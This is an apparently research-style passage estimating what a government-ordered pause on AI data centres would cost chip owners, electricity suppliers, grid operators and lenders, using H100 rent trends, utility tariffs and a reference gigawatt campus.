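Rents are better evidence of a chip's value than resale prices, because few used AI chips are sold and some owners aren't free to sell. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, found that credit agreements don't allow the neoclouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
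|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Short-term |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals |

Advertised prices can be considerably higher than what customers pay. The median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour in mid-October, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

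Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent in the five months to March 2026, even though the chip was getting older and faster ones were arriving. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes this to demand from AI agents, video generation and openly published models. Memory prices had also jumped, making new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis notes that higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life, because it stays profitable to run for longer.

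The shortage was so severe that computing power cost more on the older H100 than on the newer B200. In early September, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75 on the trading platform Ornn, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so renting one H100's worth of computing power on a B200 cost about $2.70 an hour.

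Older chips were still becoming obsolete, though. The B200's rental premium over the H200, an improved H100, shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, then widened to $1.80 by the following spring. The investor Tunguz (2026) took the wider gap as a sign that new AI models were making older chips less valuable.

All this counts against the idea that AI chips are nearly worthless after three years, but it doesn't show that they will hold their value once the shortage ends. Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. Nvidia expects supply to stay tight until at least early 2028, but it has an interest in customers believing that.

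Prices at the end of November were also far above the $2.70 an hour assumed for the reference campus, a rate from a long contract signed in 2025. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour. An owner charging that price would earn more than twice the campus's revenue even with 30 percent of its hours unsold, so a pause would cost that owner much more. But half a million chips arriving on the short-term market would push the price down.

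### The loss on the reference campus

Rents for two generations of Nvidia chips give a rough range for *o*. Amazon first rented out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later the chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli calculates a fall of 18 percent a year, or an *o* of about 0.20. The H100's rent fell by about 28 percent a year between summer 2023 and September 2026. The table's fast case rounds that up to 30 percent, or an *o* of 0.35. These rates include changes in demand as well as obsolescence, since nobody can observe the two separately.

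Rents are a reasonably good guide to a chip's value while running costs are low. A buyer pays for the rents a chip will earn, so if those fall by a steady percentage each year, its price should too. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, which still leaves most of the rent as profit. As rents approach running costs, the chip's value falls faster than its rent.

| Fall in value at the reference campus | After one year idle | After two years idle |
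|---|---|---|
| Chips, fast obsolescence (*o* = 0.35) | $10.6 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Chips, slow obsolescence (*o* = 0.20) | $6.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Chips, no obsolescence (*o* = 0) | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Building, power and cooling, in every case | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

The slow case is close to what the owner would report if it depreciated the chips over six years, and the fast case is nearer to what it would report over three. Burry's dispute with the cloud companies is therefore also about which case is more realistic.

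The campus's figures fit the slow case better. It earns about $11 billion a year after running costs. If the owner needs a 6 percent return on its $50 billion, that takes $3 billion a year, and depreciation of the building takes another $0.6 billion. The remaining $7.4 billion would cover a loss of about a fifth of the chips' value each year. If the chips became obsolete quickly, the campus would be a poor investment even without a pause.

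The building, power and cooling equipment cost $15 billion, which the table spreads over 25 years. CFO Dive (2026) reports that Microsoft adopted a 25-year life for its data centers in July 2026, up from 15. A 15-year life would raise the loss to $1 billion a year. Some of this equipment might gain value during a pause, since grid connections and working transformers are hard to get. But Rajgopal warns that new chips may need different buildings, power and cooling, so an old hall could need expensive changes before it could house them.

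Adding these losses to the $11 billion of net revenue that the campus forgoes each year would overstate the cost of a pause. The chips would lose nearly as much value if they were running, and the revenue would normally pay for that. A pause costs the owner the lost revenue minus any value that the chips keep because of the pause. If obsolescence continues at the slow rate, the only saving is a little wear, and the pause costs about $10 billion for one year or $21 billion for two.

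### When everybody's chips are off

A worldwide pause could preserve much more of the chips' value. Old chips rent for less once somebody installs new ones and offers cheaper computing power. If nobody can install new chips, the reference campus faces the same competitors throughout the pause. With *o* at zero, its chips would be worth about $7 billion more after one year than if they had kept running in a normal market, and about $12 billion more after two. The pause would then cost the owner about $4 billion for one year or $10 billion for two, less than half as much as when obsolescence continues.

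That is close to the best case. If chip factories kept running, the hardware overhang would erase most of the value the old chips had kept. Closing the factories would help, but engineers could keep designing better chips, and the first ones made after the factories reopened might be a bigger improvement than usual.

Owners might get far less than these values if they sold their chips during the pause, because buyers would worry that governments might extend it. A buyer who thought there was a one-in-four chance that the chips would never run again would pay at least a quarter less.

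Rents could reach $18 an hour after a 90 percent cut in supply. At that rate, an accelerator that ran all year would earn about $158,000, more than twice what its hardware cost. Most of its value would come from the permission to run, so owners would compete hard for that permission.

Cutting every owner's capacity by the same percentage would do much less damage to the industry than shutting some owners down completely. Suppose a company owned ten reference campuses and had to idle nine. At $18 an hour, the tenth would earn about two thirds of what all ten had earned before. A company with only one campus would earn nothing if that campus had to close. Customers would pay for the difference through higher rents, although owners with long fixed-price contracts couldn't raise their rents so easily.

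A pause in one country would not stop obsolescence, even if that country were the United States. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If that share still held at the end of 2026, an American pause would idle about 37 million H100-equivalents. Factories making 35 million a year could supply that many to other countries in about 13 months. Foreign owners would earn high rents in the meantime, and American owners would then have to compete with a larger stock of newer chips when they restarted. After a two-year pause, the fast case might be the better guide to their losses.

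### Opening late and switching off

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, built a financial model of a new 100-megawatt data center. The model covers 12 years of operation plus the site's value afterwards, with new chips every four years. For an American site worth about $10 billion, opening a year late costs $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. They say the analysis is similar for a one-gigawatt site, which suggests that a year's delay would cost about $5.4 billion at a site the size of the reference campus.

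Almost all of the estimated 5.4 percent loss in the site's value comes from waiting. The model discounts future cash at 6 percent a year after inflation, so pushing every payment and receipt back by one year lowers the site's value by 5.7 percent. The developer gets its revenue later but also pays for most of the site later, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction. Paying later helps enough that, because the model counts cash by the year, one extra month of delay raises the site's value if it moves the chip purchase into the next year.

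The owner of a running site has already bought the chips. In the same model, a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Switching it off for its first full year would therefore lose more than $2 billion of revenue, about four times the cost of opening a year late. If the chips kept becoming obsolete while idle, the owner would never recover most of that money, because they would restart with a year less of useful life.

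The Carnegie estimate is more applicable to a worldwide pause in which nobody installs better chips. The idle chips would then keep most of their value, and their earnings would be delayed, much as they are when a site opens late. On that assumption, the reference campus would lose about $4 billion in a year. That is not far from Carnegie's $5.4 billion, although the Carnegie site initially earns about twice as much per gigawatt.

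A pause would also affect many campuses still under construction. A developer that hadn't yet received its chips would face something like the Carnegie cost, and might be able to order a newer model in time for the campus to open. A developer whose chips arrived a week before the pause would lose the years in which those chips would have been most profitable.

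## Who pays for the unused electricity, and what happens to the grid?

The owner of the reference campus spends about $600 million a year on electricity. With the servers off, the owner would still owe roughly $70 million to $500 million a year, depending on its contracts. That is small compared with $12 billion of lost revenue, but it matters much more to the companies that built power lines and generating plants for the campus. If the owner stops paying, those companies or other electricity customers bear the loss.

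### How data centers buy power

An American data center pays for electricity and for the wires that deliver it. In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy usually provides both. In Ohio, AEP Ohio provides the wires, and the customer either picks a separate supplier or takes electricity that AEP Ohio buys at auction. State regulators approve each utility's tariff, its published list of prices and conditions. Large customers pay a demand charge based on their highest power draw in the month, because the utility has to build for that peak.

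Technology companies also sign power purchase agreements (PPAs), long contracts to buy electricity from a particular plant. Under a physical PPA, the buyer receives the electricity and can usually resell what it doesn't need. Many wind and solar PPAs are purely financial. The plant sells its electricity on the market, and the buyer pays the plant the difference when the market price is below the agreed price and receives the difference when it is above. For example, a buyer that has guaranteed $50 per megawatt-hour for one terawatt-hour a year pays $5 million a year when the market price is $45. If a pause pushed the price down to $35, the buyer would pay $15 million a year, whether or not its own data centers were running.

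Some campuses have their own power plants, because a grid connection can take years. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams agreed to build about 400 megawatts of gas-fired plants for Meta in Ohio, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion. Meta agreed to buy the power for ten years at a mostly fixed price.

Any of these arrangements can include take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses it.

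### Minimum charges, exit fees and collateral

Regulators have recently put such minimums into tariffs for data centers because they feared that utilities would build lines for customers who never arrived or soon left. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered a data center tariff for AEP Ohio to protect other customers from the cost of underused lines (PUCO, 2025). It adopted a settlement backed by AEP Ohio and the state's consumer advocate over a rival one from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created a similar rate class, GS-5, which starts on 1 January 2027. It covers Dominion customers with demand of at least 25 megawatts whose average use is at least 75 percent of their peak.

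The Ohio terms below are for a large new data center and come from the tariff book that AEP Ohio (2026) issued in August.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of growing use, then 8 more | 14 years, including up to 4 of growing use |
| Minimum demand on the bill | 85% of contracted capacity | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation |
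| Leaving early | After 5 years at full capacity, for 36 months of minimum charges | All remaining minimum charges |
| Reducing capacity | Up to 25%, if another data center takes it | 20% free, plus 30% if another customer takes it |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, none for the strongest companies | $1.5 million per megawatt, less up to 70% for good credit |

These ways of leaving or shrinking a contract would hardly help in a pause of one or two years. Dominion's customers must give 36 months' notice of each reduction. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer giving up capacity can't sell it, and the new user must be another data center on the same tariff, which would also be idle during a pause.

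Most operators would probably rather keep paying for unused capacity than give up their grid connections, because once a utility has reassigned a campus's capacity to another customer, getting a new connection could take longer than the pause.

Ohio tightened its rules in 2026. Data centers that signed contracts before July 2025 were at first exempt, but the tariff that took effect in April makes them pay for at least 60 percent of their contracted capacity or recent peak. Since late August, a data center that wants to return to AEP Ohio's standard electricity supply has had to give 180 days' notice and pay for a separate purchasing process. A data center whose supplier dropped it during a pause would have to plan its restart half a year ahead or pay spot prices.

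Virginia's rules leave a larger gap. The 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to customers who sign up and start service from January 2027, so they would cover hardly any data centers if a pause began early that year. Customers that Dominion already served before 2016 are also exempt from the minimum demand charges.

### The bill for an idle campus

A gigawatt campus would connect to AEP Ohio's high-voltage transmission lines, for which it would pay $6.74 per kilowatt of demand each month. With the servers off, AEP Ohio would still bill it for 850 megawatts:

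850,000 kilowatts × $6.74 × 12 months = $69 million a year

At full power the campus would pay about $84 million for transmission, so switching it off would save less than a fifth of that. These figures leave out taxes and several other charges.

The other $515 million or so of the campus's running bill pays for the electricity itself, and the supply contract determines how much of that stops when the campus is idled. The take-or-pay rows below assume that the campus must still buy 85 percent of its usual 8 terawatt-hours, at about $64 per megawatt-hour. The Dominion row, which is the least certain, assumes that $100 million of the running bill is demand charges for wires, $200 million is demand charges for generation, and the rest stops when the campus stops using electricity.

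| How the reference campus buys power | Yearly bill while idle |
|---|---|
| AEP Ohio wires, supply that stops with use | $69 million |
| Dominion's minimum charges | $205 million |
| AEP Ohio wires, take-or-pay supply, power resold at $40 per megawatt-hour | $235 million |
| AEP Ohio wires, take-or-pay supply, no resale | $507 million |

The first two bills could be about $120 million higher for the first year. Ohio and Virginia are in the region managed by PJM, the largest American grid operator, where customers also pay to keep power plants available for times of high demand. A customer's share normally depends on how much electricity it used during the previous summer's peak hours, so these charges can continue for more than a year after a shutdown.

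In the worst case in the table, the owner saves only $93 million of its $600 million electricity bill, which would raise its loss from a year of idling from $11 billion to about $11.5 billion. Across 36 reference campuses, the bill for unused electricity would be between $2.5 billion and $18 billion a year.

### Could the operator refuse to pay?

An operator ordered to shut down would probably claim force majeure, which excuses a party to a contract when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. But the operator could still pay for the electricity during a pause, even though it couldn't use it. The Edison Electric Institute's standard contract for wholesale power excludes force majeure claims based on a buyer's inability to use or resell the power economically. Many power purchase agreements also have a change-in-law clause, but it usually covers new costs for the generator,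 such as a carbon tax.

An American appeals court considered a similar problem in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986). The utility had promised to buy 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. It stopped taking the coal after cheaper electricity became available and its regulator refused to let it pass the extra cost on to customers. Its contract excused it if a government order prevented it from using the coal. The court held that the regulator had only made the coal unprofitable to burn, and upheld damages of $181 million. A pause order would stop an operator from using the electricity in its servers, so an operator with the same clause would have a better case. The seller could reply that the operator could still resell the power.

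Tariffs could cause different disputes. AEP Ohio's customers owe the minimum "regardless of the customer choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend, or terminate service". An operator could argue that it hadn't chosen to stop, but this looks weak because the formula for the minimum demand doesn't depend on why the customer stopped. Dominion's customers get an exemption for planned maintenance, but a two-year shutdown would hardly resemble that.

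The exit fee is a worse risk. Under GS-5, a customer that "ceases operations" owes all its remaining minimum charges. If two years of idling counted as ceasing operations, a campus with 12 years left on its contract could owe about $2.5 billion, on the assumptions in the table. A pause law could prevent this by stating that temporary idling doesn't count. Lawmakers could also suspend the minimum charges, but then somebody else would have to pay for the lines.

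### If the operator can't pay

Collateral should protect the utilities through a one- or two-year pause. In Ohio, the campus's minimum transmission charges add up to about $750 million over a 12-year contract, so it would have to post about $375 million in collateral at signing, enough to cover more than five idle years. Dominion would hold up to $1.5 billion, or $450 million from a customer with excellent credit.

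In Ohio, the utility has the least protection against companies with high credit ratings and plenty of cash, because they provide no collateral. The pause might lower those ratings. AEP Ohio can ask for more collateral if a customer's finances worsen, but by then the customer may have nothing left to give. A bank's letter of credit is safer for the utility, since the bank has to pay if the customer doesn't.

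If the collateral runs out, a utility can ask its regulator to raise other customers' rates. The Virginia State Corporation Commission says the law requires it to give Dominion an opportunity to recover reasonable and prudent costs and earn a fair return. Dominion's shareholders would therefore bear the loss mainly if the commission decided the company should never have built the lines. Under the Ohio settlement, Power Magazine reports, AEP Ohio must propose a way to credit exit fees and seized collateral to retail customers, which would offset some of their costs.

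An independent power producer cannot recover its losses by raising other customers' rates. If the supplier in the take-or-pay example lost its contract and sold the same electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, it would lose about $166 million a year. It could claim that money from the operator, alongside the operator's lenders and other creditors. A plant beside the campus with no grid connection would lose the $438 million, minus what it saved on fuel.

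### What a sudden loss of gigawatts does

Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. If a lot of demand disappears, the surplus energy speeds up the generators, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators can lower the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that hold voltage up when lines are heavily loaded.

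Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has already had several such losses. On 10 July 2024 a failed lightning arrester caused six brief faults on a transmission line within 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data centers switched to backup power. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, traces most of the loss to controls that disconnect data centers from the grid after three disturbances in a minute. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third fault and stayed off for hours. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage at 7 percent above normal, but neither endangered the grid.

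A larger loss on 22 July 2026 showed how one disconnection can cause another. After a line failed, 2,970 megawatts of data centers disconnected from the grid. According to PJM, the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by almost 3,800 megawatts, or 4 percent, and its operators took nine minutes to restore the balance. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that people could feel the voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

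The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of how much demand the eastern grid, which covers most of the United States east of the Rockies, could lose at once. Losing 1,500 megawatts of demand raised the frequency by 0.047 hertz. At that rate, it would take a loss of about 16,000 megawatts to raise it by half a hertz, and NERC's rules allow generators to disconnect after about ten minutes at that frequency. The real limit depends on the time of day and which generators are running, and a much smaller loss would cause local voltage problems.

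Buterin's expiring licence could come close to that limit. All licensed chips would stop in the same second, although their servers would still draw 25 to 40 percent of normal power. If half of the world's 40 gigawatts of AI data centers were on the eastern grid, demand there would drop by 12 to 15 gigawatts, three to four times the loss of July 2026. Engineers could avoid this sudden drop by making each chip stop at a random time in the few hours after its licence expires.

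### Staging the shutdown and the restart

Few binding rules govern how fast a data center may leave the grid. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that loads can drop or oscillate within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. After finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads, NERC issued an alert in May, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven actions, but they aren't mandatory and carry no penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

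In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of 2026. Rules on staying connected during disturbances should follow in 2027. PJM (2026) has proposed its own rules, but the commission has objected that PJM's tariff sets no ramp rates, which limit how fast large customers may change their electricity use. An authority planning a pause would therefore have to set those limits itself.

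Suppose PJM's region had 10 gigawatts of AI data centers to shut down. The shutdown could proceed in 20 steps of 500 megawatts, ten minutes apart. Each step would be a third of the loss that the grid absorbed without trouble in 2024, and ten minutes is slightly longer than PJM needed to recover from the much larger loss of 2026. The whole process would take a little over three hours, only slightly longer than an orderly shutdown of the servers. Campuses close to one another should shut down one at a time, so that operators can adjust the local voltage before the next step.

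The time of day also matters. Power Magazine notes that generators already at their minimum output can't turn down any further, so a mild spring night would be a bad time to shut the data centers down. A weekday morning would be better, because homes and offices would be using more power as the data centers used less. Grid operators would need the schedule several hours ahead, even if the authorities wanted to surprise the chips' owners.

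Reconnecting too much demand at once can cause the opposite problem, and NERC recommends that utilities agree on ramp rates with large customers in advance. A campus that takes four weeks to test and restart its racks would add only about 36 megawatts a day. The bigger swings would come later, when engineers start and stop test jobs on the whole cluster.

### Prices, gas turbines and restarted reactors

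Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. That is less than 2 percent of the world's total. In November the IEA projected that data centers' use would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Idling 36 reference campuses would save about 290 terawatt-hours a year, or 1 percent of world electricity use. The estimate may be too high, since it assumes that the campuses would otherwise run close to full load all year.

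The effect would be larger in the United States. If three quarters of the idle campuses were there, American demand would fall by about 5 percent. Wholesale prices would also fall because the most expensive plants would run less often. If shutting down 10 gigawatts in PJM's region lowered the average price by $5 to $10 per megawatt-hour, which is a guess, PJM's other customers would save $3.5 billion to $7 billion a year. Most of that money would come from power plant owners' income. Households on fixed rates might wait a year or more to see any savings.

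Capacity prices, which plants receive for being available, would respond even more slowly. PJM's auctions set them in advance, and the price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the cost of the last three auctions, to existing and expected data centers. A one-year pause starting in January 2027 would end before these prices could fall, because the auctions have already fixed them until May 2028. They would fall after that only if PJM expected demand to stay low.

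A pause would also give the grid time to catch up. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM's region would have power shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what its planning standard allows. A year or two without growth in AI demand could let new plants and lines come into service before demand rises further, though investors might stop building them if they thought the pause would last.

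A gas plant beside a data center could sell its power elsewhere if it had a strong grid connection and the price covered its fuel. Inspectors would first have to seal the line between the plant and the campus. A plant without such a connection would stand idle. Its owner could perhaps sell or lease the turbines, because manufacturers already have years of orders to fill. But many of those orders come from data center developers, so a long pause could turn the turbine shortage into a surplus.

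Restarted nuclear plants depend more on their customers' ability to pay than on whether the customers' chips are running. Constellation is reviving the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, under a 20-year power purchase agreement with Microsoft. The reactor should supply the grid with about 7 terawatt-hours a year. Analysts have estimated that Microsoft will pay roughly $100 per megawatt-hour. At that price, if a pause lowered the market price to $40, the contract would cost Microsoft $420 million a year more than the power was worth, which the company could easily afford.

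A pause would pose a greater risk to a plant restart at an earlier stage. NextEra plans to reopen the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in early 2029, with Google buying most of the power for 25 years. A two-year pause beginning in 2027 would come during that work, when NextEra could still stop spending if it doubted that Google would want the electricity.

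## Who bears the debt when the revenue stops?

While idle, the reference campus might owe its electricity suppliers up to $500 million a year and its lenders almost 15 times as much. An owner that had borrowed 70 percent of the construction cost would miss a payment in the fifth month of a pause unless the lenders agreed to wait. Whether the lenders eventually lost money would depend mainly on how long the pause lasted and whether anyone else was installing newer chips.

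### Who has borrowed, and how much

The largest technology companies are the safest borrowers. Until this year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid for most of their data centers out of cash flow. Morgan Stanley calculates that their debt is only about 1.3 times their yearly operating earnings, according to the Chinese news report *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* (高). They could keep paying their lenders through a two-year pause.

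Other borrowers depend much more on rent from AI computing. Neoclouds borrow against their chips. Developers borrow through special-purpose companies that each own a single site and lease it to a technology company. Many of these loans are private credit, which investment funds and insurers provide directly instead of through banks or public bond markets.

| Obligation | Amount | What it covers |
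|---|---|---|
| Debt of seven large companies | About $800 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
| Leases they have signed that haven't started | Over $1 trillion | Future rent, at face value |
| Their take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion | The most they might have to pay |
| Public debt tied to advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion | All borrowers, as of October 2026 |
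| Private credit to AI-related companies | Over $200 billion | Estimate from January 2026 |
| Anthropic's purchases and leases | $901 billion | Payments up to 2045 |

The first four figures come from the Federal Reserve's November stability report, as described in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). The private credit estimate comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Anthropic's total comes from its amended share prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

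Adding these figures together would count the same money several times. An AI developer promises to rent computing power from a cloud company, the cloud company leases a building to provide it, and the building's owner uses the lease to get a loan. If the AI developer stops paying, the loss passes along this chain until it reaches a company that can afford it.

### What the contracts promise

CoreWeave usually puts the chips for a large customer into a subsidiary, which borrows against the chips and the customer's contract. In July 2025 one subsidiary borrowed $2.6 billion to supply OpenAI. Loans like this come with covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep meeting, such as earning comfortably more than its debt payments. They often also have cross-default clauses, which let a lender demand repayment after a default on another loan. CoreWeave guarantees its subsidiaries' loans,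 so trouble at one subsidiary could spread to the whole company.

CoreWeave's lenders have been flexible so far. In its 2025 share prospectus, the company disclosed that it had broken technical terms of a $7.6 billion loan and the lenders had waived the breaches. At the end of 2025, lenders also relaxed the tests on the OpenAI loan after construction delays. But in both cases the lenders could still expect customers to pay, which they couldn't count on during a pause.

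Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is financed differently. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture building it, and Meta owns the rest. The financing includes about $27 billion of bonds that run until 2049, but Meta has committed to rent the campus for only four years at a time. To reassure the bondholders, Meta gave a residual-value guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap. A pause could therefore cost Meta billions of dollars that don't appear as debt in its accounts.

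Chipmakers give similar guarantees on chips used as collateral for loans, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). These guarantees might be less reliable in a pause, because lenders would claim on them just as the chipmakers' own sales were falling.

Anthropic has mostly contracted to buy computing power instead of borrowing to build its own. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, and can end the agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Its contracts with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion,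 but from early 2027 either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic's own customers have committed to far less. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in those six months, but it has $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year from October 2026. In November it sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press. If all that money went to the company, it would cover about 14 months of these payments.

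One of Anthropic's contracts lets it postpone payment. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The interest is 9 percent a year, or 13 percent during a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. Broadcom would go without the cash in the meantime, and after two years each $1 billion of postponed rent would have grown to $1.19 billion at the lower rate or $1.29 billion at the higher one.

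Broadcom may have taken on more of this risk in a separate deal. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion for a special-purpose company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Broadcom was to support the value of the chips for lenders holding the safer classes of debt.

### Would a shutdown order excuse payment?

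A borrower would probably still have to repay its loans. Loan agreements rarely excuse a company from payment when a government orders its business closed, since the order doesn't stop it from sending money.

Equipment leases can be just as strict. In a finance lease, the lessor mainly supplies the money and someone else supplies the equipment. Under the commercial code that nearly all American states have adopted, a business that accepts equipment under such a lease generally has to keep paying even if the equipment turns out to be useless. A company leasing chips this way would probably still owe rent while they were sealed.

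Building leases vary more, as the Covid closures showed. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), an Illinois bankruptcy court excused a restaurant from up to three quarters of its rent because its lease had a clause covering government orders. The restaurant still owed the rest because it could use its kitchen for takeaway meals. But in *Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York* (2021), a federal court made Gap pay full rent for stores it had temporarily closed, because its lease put that risk on the tenant. A two-year pause during a 15-year data center lease looks more like Gap's case, unless the lease has a clause like the restaurant's.

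Who bears the loss on a contract for computing power would depend largely on whom the order named. Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers as they deliver capacity. If a government shut Google's data centers, Google couldn't deliver, so Anthropic could probably stop paying for them. If the government instead banned Anthropic from training models but left Google's chips running, Anthropic would still owe its minimum payment. But AI developers have less money than the largest cloud companies, and if one went bankrupt, much of the loss would fall on its suppliers anyway.

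### The reference campus, month by month

Suppose the owner of the reference campus has borrowed $35 billion of its $50 billion cost at 7 percent interest. The owner repays a $25 billion loan on the chips in equal instalments over five years, and for now pays only interest on a $10 billion loan on the building. The lenders hold a reserve equal to three months of payments, or about $1.9 billion. The tenant pays a month in arrears and pays nothing for time after the shutdown. Staff, insurance, taxes and minimum electricity charges cost $30 million a month. These terms are assumptions, and a campus built by Microsoft might have no loans of its own.

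In a normal year, the owner would earn $11 billion after running costs and pay lenders $7.45 billion. Its debt service coverage ratio (earnings divided by debt payments) would be about 1.5.

| Month of the pause | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tenant pays its last $1 billion bill. The owner pays lenders about $620 million. |
| 3 | Coverage over the past 12 months falls to 1.1, below an assumed minimum of 1.2. Lenders can declare a default. |
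| 4 | After this month's payment, less than $300 million is left. |
| 5 | The owner can't pay the $610 million due. |
| 6 | After a short grace period, lenders can demand the remaining $33 billion at once, and cross-default clauses may affect the owner's other loans. |
| 7 to 12 | The lenders agree to wait, or the owner files for bankruptcy, which temporarily stops them from taking the chips. |
| 12 to 24 | The owner restarts the campus, or the lenders take it over and wait. |

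If the lenders accepted interest alone from the first month, the same money would last about 12 months instead of four. The owner might then get through a one-year pause without missing a payment, but would still have to pay for the restart.

Seizing the chips wouldn't help lenders much during the pause. They could become the legal owners, but they couldn't break the seals and would get a poor price if they sold, so most would do better to wait.

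Iris Energy, a Bitcoin miner that is now the neocloud IREN, had a similar problem in 2022. Its subsidiaries had borrowed about $100 million against their mining machines. When the price of Bitcoin fell, the machines earned about $2 million a month, while the loan payments were $7 million a month. The parent company hadn't guaranteed the loans, so it let the subsidiaries default. It lost the machines but kept its sites, and later put AI chips in some of them. It would be harder for CoreWeave to do the same, because it has guaranteed its subsidiaries' debts.

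### When would the lenders lose money?

If the lenders waited for payment and added the unpaid interest to the debt, the owner would owe about $37.5 billion after one year or $40 billion after two. The table compares these debts with the value of the campus at restart, using the three rates of obsolescence from the earlier estimates.

| Reference campus at restart | After one year | After two years |
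|---|---|---|
| Debt, including unpaid interest | $37.5 billion | $40.1 billion |
| Value with no obsolescence | $49.1 billion | $48.1 billion |
| Value with slow obsolescence | $42.8 billion | $36.8 billion |
| Value with fast obsolescence | $38.8 billion | $30.8 billion |

After a one-year pause, the campus would be worth more than its debt in every case, though only barely if chips became obsolete quickly. After two years, the lenders would be short by $3 billion with slow obsolescence or $9 billion with fast obsolescence, and the owner would lose its entire $15 billion investment. If nobody had installed better chips, the lenders would still be fully covered. Lenders therefore have a strong interest in a pause being worldwide and including chip production.

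These values assume that the chips are new at the start and that demand is normal at the restart. Lenders who sold a campus in a hurry could get much less for it, especially if other lenders were selling at the same time.

### Could the losses spread to the financial system?

Shareholders lose first, and many of them are ordinary people whose pension funds own technology stocks. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-debt vehicles hold much of the riskier debt that finances data centers. Investors in those funds might not be able to withdraw their money. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that some private credit funds were already limiting withdrawals in November. Such limits slow a panic, but they also keep savers from leaving funds that are losing money.

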